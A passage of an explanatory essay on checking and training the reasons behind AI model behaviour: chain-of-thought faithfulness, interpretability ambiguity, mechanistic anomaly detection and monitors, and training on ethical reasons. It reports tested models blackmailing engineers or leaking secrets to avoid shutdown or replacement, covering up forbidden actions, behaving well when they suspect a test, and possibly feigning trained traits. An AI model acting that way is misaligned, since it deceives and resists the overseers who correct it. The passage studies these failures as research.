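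Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. But the models had the removed steps in context when they wrote the remaining ones. For instance, choosing a substitution may contribute little to an answer given immediately but still determine what the model writes next. The score does not measure this influence because the model has to answer right after the step. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture every causal pathway.

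A further experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened chains of thought, and its own chains on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488 while accuracy stayed at 88%. The paper reports this as a 66% reduction, but 488 is two-thirds of 732, so the model had learned to do without about a third of the text.

A low score can also reflect a strength. If someone changes "7 × 8 = 56" to "7 × 8 = 58" and the model still uses 56, the step gets a low score, though the model may have read the step and corrected the mistake.

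Zhao and colleagues also looked for an internal difference between steps models use and steps they ignore. They averaged the internal states for high-scoring steps, subtracted the average for low-scoring ones, and added the difference to a model's state while it processed an altered step that it had ignored. In a Qwen model, at the most responsive layer, this made the model give a wrong answer in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size. The reverse change, meant to make models ignore a misleading step, corrected 54% of a Llama model's wrong answers on MATH, but random changes corrected 48%.

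Decorative steps, like any unused chain of thought, don't mean that the answer depends on the wrong features. The score measures only the size of a step's effect, so a mistake that leads the model to a wrong answer can score as highly as a correct calculation.

### Models that learned from the wrong maze

Kambhampati's group intervened in training instead. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before each path, the training text listed the steps of A*, a search algorithm that first explores the squares with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. A program could check every step in these traces, which nobody can do for the long, ambiguous text that large models write.

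For a second group of models, the researchers swapped the traces between problems. Each maze still came with its own correct path, but the trace described a search through a different maze. The models then tried new mazes of the kind they had trained on, as well as open caves made by a random walk:

| Training mazes | Traces in training | New mazes of the same kind | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
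| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| With random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| With random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

Models did much better when they wrote a trace, but it didn't matter whether the trace was about the right maze. The models with swapped traces never wrote a valid search before a correct path, so their paths are unlikely to have come from the traces. A model that solves 95% of unfamiliar cave mazes must be responding to where the walls are. At least for this kind of maze, the model's internal processing depended on the right features even though its written reasoning was nonsensical.

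It is unclear why the traces helped. Extra text may let a model do more computation before it answers. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 result from New York University in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought.

Further training with the type of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1 made the models more accurate but didn't consistently improve their traces. For the model trained on correct traces of mazes with random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the corresponding model trained on mazes without loops, that share stayed between 97% and 98%.

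Kambhampati and colleagues correctly describe the swapping as a causal intervention, but it intervenes on the training data rather than the finished model. It shows that training can work without meaningful traces. A model trained on correct traces might still derive its path from the trace. To test this, researchers would have to alter a trace while the model was writing it.

The failures in the caves reveal more about what the models learned from correct traces. A* works on mazes with or without loops, but the model that had imitated it on mazes without loops solved none of the caves, so it hadn't learned the algorithm in a form that carried over to them. These models had only about 380 million parameters, although the group reports largely consistent results after training an existing 8-billion-parameter model in the same ways.

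### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether intervention tests single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to calculate this, such as

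$$(a \text{ or } b) \text{ and not } (a \text{ and } b), \qquad (a \text{ and not } b) \text{ or } (b \text{ and not } a).$$

Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms against the network. Both passed every interchange intervention, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network's neurons. The researchers also started from circuits, parts of the network that could do the task alone. They found 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

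Larger networks made the problem worse. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on more logical operations at once reduced the number, up to about four operations. This reduction fits the contravariance principle that harder tasks have fewer solutions.

One reply is that stronger tests would remove some of the ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two places, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Deleting either copy leaves the behaviour unchanged, so $A$ alone and $B$ alone each seem to explain it. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally small. But if $X$ is 1 and a researcher sets only $A$ to 0, the network still outputs 1 because of $B$, whereas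 an explanation that mentions only $A$ predicts 0. Changing one component at a time therefore rules out every explanation except the one that includes both.

Earlier researchers found such backups in language models too, with some components taking over when others stopped working, according to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026). So even if an answer stays the same when a component is removed, the model may normally use that component to produce it. Patching can cause the opposite mistake of crediting a pathway that is normally dormant, because the inserted state may activate it.

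Researchers still disagree about whether the ambiguity matters in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits for the same behaviour in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but concluded that the circuits computed the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

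Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation only needs to help people predict and control a system. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

Much of the disagreement between explanations doesn't affect whether a system is right for the right reason. Both ways of calculating "exclusive or" depend on both inputs, which determine the right answer. The disagreement would matter if a chatbot were responding to deception according to one explanation and to the word "trick" according to another. But researchers could test those explanations, because they make different predictions about the birthday-card request.

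### When the mapping does the work

The mapping that researchers use for an interchange intervention can also perform a step that they then attribute to the network. Suppose one layer of the adding network stores 2, 3 and 4 separately, and the next adds all three at once. A mapping could convert the stored numbers into new coordinates, $x + y$, $y$ and $z$, which are 5, 3 and 4. The researcher replaces 5 with 7, and the mapping converts the coordinates back into 4, 3 and 4. The network then answers 11, as the two-step algorithm predicts, although only the mapping calculated $x + y$ as a separate step.

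Sutter and colleagues prove the much more general result that, if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, researchers can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it, with perfect accuracy. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has a state that would produce it. A powerful mapping can then compute the input from the internal state, run the algorithm itself, and write back a state that makes the network give the predicted answer.

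Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice too. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to supply "Juana". With complicated mappings, they got perfect accuracy from models whose parameters were still random and which couldn't do the task.

The theorem proves that a perfect mapping exists, but it doesn't prove that the mapping will work on inputs the researchers didn't use to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on names that weren't in its training data, it failed. Researchers can therefore test a mapping on new inputs and check whether it works just as well on an untrained network.

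Another remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which combine a layer's numbers by scaling and adding them. In the mango task, the accuracy of linear mappings followed the model's progress through training much more closely. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that the choice of permitted operations should depend on what people want from an explanation. It also notes that nobody at the time knew of a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represented non-linearly, which suggests that the restriction might do little harm.

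But linear mappings can also mislead, as the adding example shows. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear mappings link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable researchers are looking for. In one test, a mapping let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Stricter mappings avoided this but missed meaningful representations in more demanding tasks.

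### Is this output happening for the usual reason?

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes asking a narrower question about a model, whether a new output arises for the same reason as its outputs in training. In the example of the diamond in the vault, the method would work like this:

1. Collect cases in which the predictor expects the cameras to show the diamond, and in which the diamond really does stay in the vault.
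2. Find an explanation, based on the predictor's parameters, of why it makes these predictions. It might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms.
3. When a new plan also leads the predictor to expect the diamond on camera, check whether the same explanation accounts for that prediction.

If a thief will replace the diamond with a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same, but the explanation no longer holds because the diamond's atoms haven't stayed in place. The developers can then reject the plan without knowing how the theft works.

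Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside a model, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. It should therefore ignore a strange input that the model processes normally and flag an ordinary-looking input that the model processes unusually. The Alignment Research Center hopes it would also catch a model that answers honestly in training so that it will be deployed, and then starts to lie. Both behaviours might use the same parts of the model, but its answers would vary with its beliefs during training and with its strategy after deployment.

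The method can detect when a model's reasons change, but not when they were wrong from the start. A chatbot that learned the word rule would refuse the costume request for the same reason it refused requests in training, so the refusal would not look anomalous. Developers therefore need a set of cases where they already trust the model's reasons.

They also need a definition of an explanation, which the Alignment Research Center didn't have when it made the proposal. It was developing heuristic arguments, which estimate how a network will behave without proving it and can be corrected later. It also considered causal scrubbing. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes this as testing a hypothesis by replacing internal states in ways that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is right.

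*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested a simpler method, training detectors to flag cases in which a model's internal features differed substantially from those in training. The detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks. But they measure how unusual the internal activity is, and don't explain what produced the output.

*Returning to ARC* describes the aims of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano returned to lead in 2026. ARC now wants to explain why a model behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict how the model will behave in other situations, and train against the problems this reveals. It has recently spent little time on using the causes of a model's predictions to improve training, because the main obstacle is finding explanations at all. For example, researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6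 solves a type of maths problem, but they can't predict that rate from how the model works.

According to Christiano, the plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He estimates about a 10% chance that the researchers will achieve their most ambitious goals before AI makes their work obsolete.

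### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain fully how neural networks work by breaking them into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

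One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning is becoming a less useful guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic also needs to investigate cases where its models misbehaved, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on finding out what influenced the model when it acted.

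The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text than with complete explanations. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A translation can suggest what to look for but, like a probe, can't establish that what it finds affects the model's behaviour. If the translation reads "this is probably a test" just before a model behaves well, researchers still have to remove that part of the model's internal state and see whether the good behaviour disappears.

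## Training on reasons as well as actions

Developers can try to train the right reasons into a model instead of checking for them after training. To do this, they select for the reasoning the model displays as well as for its answers or actions. Early experiments with this process-based selection used school mathematics, where people can usually agree on whether a step is sound.

### Grading each step

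Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a DeepMind language model on word problems for schoolchildren. One version learned from its own solutions that had reached the correct answer, even if the steps were wrong. Another imitated complete solutions written by people. The two versions got similar shares of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But when people read a sample of the solutions with correct answers, they found mistakes in 19.8% of those from the first version and 11.4% of those from the second. These figures are rough because the readers often disagreed. One solution included the line "there are 2 days in a day" but reached the correct answer.

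The researchers also trained reward models, which read a solution and predict whether it is right. They trained one only on whether final answers were correct. Its predictions after each step agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the correctness of the final answer only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier to learn than working out the answer. When they used this reward model to choose the solutions to train on, instead of checking answers directly, the share of correct answers with faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

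This is some of the better evidence that outcome-based selection can make a model sensitive to sound reasoning. But the result probably depends on the problems. A faulty step in simple arithmetic usually makes the answer wrong, whereas most faulty solutions to Guo and colleagues' olympiad problems still reached the correct answer. A reward model trained on those answers would therefore learn much less about the steps.

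Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tried harder problems at OpenAI. They paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions and trained a reward model on the labels. It scored a solution of $T$ steps by the probability that every step was correct:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{step } t \text{ is correct})$$

Multiplying the chances for ten steps that are each 98% likely to be correct gives a score of 0.82. If the chance for one step drops to 10%, the score drops to 0.08, so one bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. When this reward model chose among many solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of a set of competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

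The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed. Labels for each step produced the best reward model. Labels based only on the final answer produced the worst, partly because they marked solutions as correct when faulty reasoning had led to the right answer. But the researchers used the reward models only to pick solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so they didn't test whether step labels would improve that model's reasoning.

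Judging steps has a further advantage when a system can influence its own evaluation. Suppose an assistant is rewarded for how satisfied its users eventually say they are. It could earn more reward by nudging them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Uesato and colleagues point out that if people judge each action by itself, the assistant gets no reward for the later change in its users' preferences.

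The method is expensive, though, and requires someone who knows what a good step looks like. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes that rewarding steps can make training unstable and reasoning needlessly long, unless developers combine it with some constraint on the whole solution.

### Teaching Claude why

In 2026, Anthropic applied a similar idea to conduct. A year earlier, it had reported that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced this behavior.

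They think the main cause was a gap in training. Most of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the tests gave it control of tools such as a company's email. They suggest that Claude, in this unfamiliar position, relied on what it had learned about AI systems from its original training text, which included a lot of science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a test gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

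The obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios. The researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had an opportunity to do something unethical and kept only those in which it didn't. Training on these reduced Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15% across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction, such as telling the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They again kept only the transcripts in which the model acted correctly, and removed the instruction before training. In these transcripts, the model was more likely to discuss its values and obligations. Training on the best set reduced misconduct to about 3%, and training on a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

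A third kind of data worked just as well with far less text. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI, and Claude gives advice. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

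| Training data | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, right action and more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The result for the advice conversations is the most interesting because they look so unlike the tests. A model trained on thousands of temptations could learn to recognise planted ones and behave well when it does. Learning to advise an engineer about a power grid is much less help in recognising them. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved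 much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the tests.

Even a broad improvement doesn't prevent all misbehavior. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models from several developers still misbehaved in other simulated settings, despite Anthropic's progress on the original blackmail tests.

### Was it the reasons or the better answers?

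"Reasoning" in these experiments means the explanation Claude gave in its reply. The researchers had switched off the separate chain of thought when they made the transcripts. So the experiments show what happens when a model learns to produce actions along with explanations, but not whether the explanations match the processing behind the actions.

The effect of the explanations is also hard to isolate. Kutasov and colleagues compared transcripts with more ethical reasoning to transcripts with less, rather than to transcripts with none. In a sample from the set with less, the model already refuses to sabotage a competitor because doing so would compromise its integrity. The extra instruction may have changed other things about the replies, such as how openly the model raised concerns or how readily it deferred to people.

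To make the advice conversations, the researchers had Claude draft a reply under an instruction to follow its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave. Claude then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it better. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, misconduct after training was 19% instead of about 1%. The first drafts presumably gave reasons too, since Claude wrote them with the constitution in mind, so giving reasons was not enough to produce the lower rate. The rewriting might have improved the reasons, the advice, or both.

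Researchers could isolate the effect of ethical reasons by rewriting every reply with equal care, then removing those reasons from half of them and leaving the advice unchanged. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) ran a similar experiment on small models in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained one model on advice that took animal suffering into account, and another on the same recommendations with practical reasons in place of the ethical ones. The model trained on ethical reasons showed more concern for animals in new conversations. But the judge scored how much concern each reply expressed, and the practical training data left out that kind of language. Testing what the models did, such as which pest-control products they ordered, would be more informative.

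Their simplest experiment gives a clearer answer, and a strange one. They trained a small model on mathematics problems whose final answers appeared in a box, and then checked whether it also boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. Some versions had an extra sentence before each solution:

| Training solutions | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Boxed answer only | 10.3% |
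| With "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| With "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}" | 94.5% |

The stated policy worked best, but an irrelevant sentence produced 62% of the same gain. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects, the weakest giving 21.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Boxing answers is very different from refusing to blackmail someone, so the proportion may not be the same in Anthropic's case. But nobody has run the corresponding control there, so it would be rash to credit all of Anthropic's improvement to the content of the reasons.

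### Two models that liked the same cheeses

A model can also learn the reasons before it is trained on the actions. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between a model's original training on text and its training on example conversations. This stage trains the model on many invented documents about its "model spec", a description of how it should behave and why.

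In one experiment, they wrote two specs that recommended the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec based these preferences on the value of affordable things, and the other on a fondness for American things. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), each on documents about a different spec, and then trained both on the same conversations about cheese.

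The copies gave different answers when the researchers asked about other subjects. The copy trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on documents about America gave more pro-American answers to questions about politics and culture. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect than training on both the documents and the cheese conversations.

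The cheese conversations were a clear example of underdetermination, since they were consistent with either value, or with no value beyond a preference for certain cheeses. The documents changed which value the model learned from the conversations. That is, they altered the model's inductive bias without changing the rewarded outputs.

Li and colleagues then tested the method on misconduct. They wrote a spec that drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence and explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The example conversations were short exchanges, but in the tests the model handled a company's email and discovered that it might be replaced. It could then leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. The main baseline was a model trained only on the example conversations, which included chain-of-thought reasoning about the spec.

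| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with a chain of thought | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Training on documents and then on conversations without any chain of thought also did better than the baseline on both models. That could be useful, because developers who train a chain of thought to look good risk making it a worse guide to what the model is doing.

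The advantage of the documents shrank as Li and colleagues increased the number of example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. When the conversations included a chain of thought, Qwen3 needed about a tenth as many with the documents as without them to reach the same result. But at the top of the range, it had almost stopped misbehaving with or without the documents. The documents may only have reduced the number of worked examples this model needed, or they may have had a further benefit that the test was too easy to reveal.

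### Explanations or more rules?

People who write specs disagree about whether to give a model detailed rules or to give it a few rules and explain the values behind them. Explaining a rule may help a model handle cases the rule's author never thought of, while a detailed rule leaves less room for misinterpretation.

Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first stated the rules plainly, the second explained the values behind each rule, and the third expanded each rule into many smaller ones, at about the same length as the explanations. Both longer specs reduced misconduct compared with the plain rules, so explanations were not the only thing that helped.

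They differed more in one kind of bad reasoning, reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time after learning the plain rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3 the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%, an effect too small to make much of. Knowing what a rule is for makes it harder for a model to misinterpret the rule, or at least leads the model to write fewer of these justifications.

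### How easily the effect disappears

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how well a motive taught through documents survives later training. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. The researchers first trained some models on documents about AI dispatchers who follow a charter with rules for sharing out the work, such as preferring qualified crews that have had fewer voyages that year. They trained others on documents about dispatchers who always hire the cheapest crew. They then trained both groups on 8,192 assignments in which the crew favored by the charter was also the cheapest.

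When the charter's crew and the cheapest crew later differed, the models followed what they had read. The main charter model chose the charter's crew 90% of the time, and the main profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This repeats the cheese result on a model with 110 billion parameters.

The researchers then repeated the training after replacing 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. Yet the charter model's answers in conversation still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as much as before.

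This small change can have a large effect because the other 98% of the assignments don't favour either motive. A model that followed the charter would get 98% of the altered set right, while one that hired the cheapest crew would get all of it right. The documents had determined which motive the model learned only while nothing else favoured one. The model may have moved further from the charter because applying it takes several comparisons, while finding the lowest price takes one.

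Real training data often contains a few examples that reward the wrong thing, such as faulty tests that a coding model can pass only by cheating. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training encourages cheating.

The models also often failed to follow rules that appeared in the documents but never in the assignments. When the assignments taught five of the charter's seven clauses, the largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't read about the charter. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank further when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents, leaving only descriptions. This matters because developers most need explanations to work in situations they can't demonstrate.

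Findings differ on whether the effects survive reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution lasted through it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of reading stories about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems mostly faded, and made no consistent difference on realistic tests. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's reinforcement learning used tasks meant to make the model harmless, which would tend to preserve what the documents taught, while OpenAI's used mathematics, coding and similar tasks with no safety training. OpenAI's documents also described what AI systems did in particular situations, rather than setting out a spec for the model itself.

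Even harmless further training can undo some of the gains. de la Fuente and Conmy took two of Li and colleagues' Qwen3 models and trained them further on ordinary questions. At its worst point, the model trained only on conversations had lost 88% of its improvement in conduct, while the one trained on the documents first had lost 39%. They ran the experiment only once, but the result suggests that training on the reasons first makes good behaviour more durable.

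### Are displayed reasons just more outputs?

An objection to this whole approach is that the reasons a model writes are outputs too. If correct actions don't establish what produced them, then neither do correct actions with good explanations, and judging the explanations raises the same problem again. Uesato and colleagues made a related point in 2022 when they warned that written steps need not represent a model's internal reasoning.

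The objection is right that judging reasons can't settle the matter by itself. Of the mechanisms in $P$, which get every training case right, let $P_{\text{reasons}}$ be those that also write an acceptable explanation. Then

$$P_{\text{reasons}} \subseteq P,$$

but the smaller set can still contain mechanisms that nobody wanted. For the chatbot that should refuse deceptive requests, it might look like this:

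| Mechanism | Passes a check on actions | Also passes a check on reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses at the word "trick" and gives no explanation | Yes | No |
| Refuses at the word "trick" and always gives the same explanation | Yes | Only if the check is lax |
| Refuses at the word "trick", but works out separately who would be deceived and writes that | Yes | Yes |
| Refuses and explains in whatever way a reviewer would approve | Yes | Yes |
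| Works out who would be deceived, and refuses because of it | Yes | Yes |

Checking the chatbot's reasons rules out the crudest mechanisms. To explain that an aunt would think she was signing a birthday card, the chatbot has to represent what she would believe. It may then be easier to learn to refuse based on that belief than to keep a separate rule about a word. A language model also chooses each word based on what it has already written, so an explanation that comes before the action can influence the action.

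The boxing experiment provides some evidence of this influence. In one version, de la Fuente and Conmy excluded the boxed answers from what the model was trained to reproduce, so it learned to write the sentence about boxes without being directly trained to box answers. It still boxed 97.4% of its answers outside mathematics. The stated policy must have affected the action in some way, although that policy was very simple.

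The objection also leaves room for training on reasons to be useful. It concerns what the training signal can prove, but developers also care which of the remaining mechanisms a model is likely to learn. The two cheese models had identical training on cheese, yet they generalised to different values.

But models can learn good reasons and the wrong behaviour at the same time. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that early versions of Gemini 3 Flash could describe the traits in their training documents before they reliably showed those traits in conversation. Data about good traits can also teach heuristics. The researchers wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they wrote examples in which it sensibly did so. The model learned to ask for clarification even of "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable,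 but there were too many of the same kind.

Baines and colleagues found a more troubling mismatch between reasoning and action when they used reinforcement learning instead of example assignments. Models that had read about the charter often used its ideas in their chain of thought to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheapest one anyway. This is roughly the reverse of Huckleberry Finn, who did the right thing while believing it was wrong. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

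A reader commenting on *Model Spec Midtraining* suggested that if a model already has a concept of itself when it is trained on the documents, it might infer that its developers want it to display certain traits and deliberately pretend to have them. One of the researchers replied that this training normally happens before a model has learned that it is an assistant with a name. That is a reasonable answer for the cheese experiment, but it doesn't cover the misconduct experiments, which started from Qwen models that had already been trained as assistants.

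Better explanations won't rule out pretence, because a model that writes what reviewers approve of will also write better explanations. Developers could instead reward a model when changing its written reasons changes its answer, which would count against the chatbot that works out the deception but refuses because of a word. They could also test whether a motive holds when acting on it becomes more expensive. Baines and colleagues did this by raising the price of the charter's crew. The charter model whose training assignments had never contradicted the charter kept choosing that crew as the price rose. The model trained on assignments of which 2% contradicted the charter gave the crew up much more often, although the two models had said much the same about the charter in conversation.
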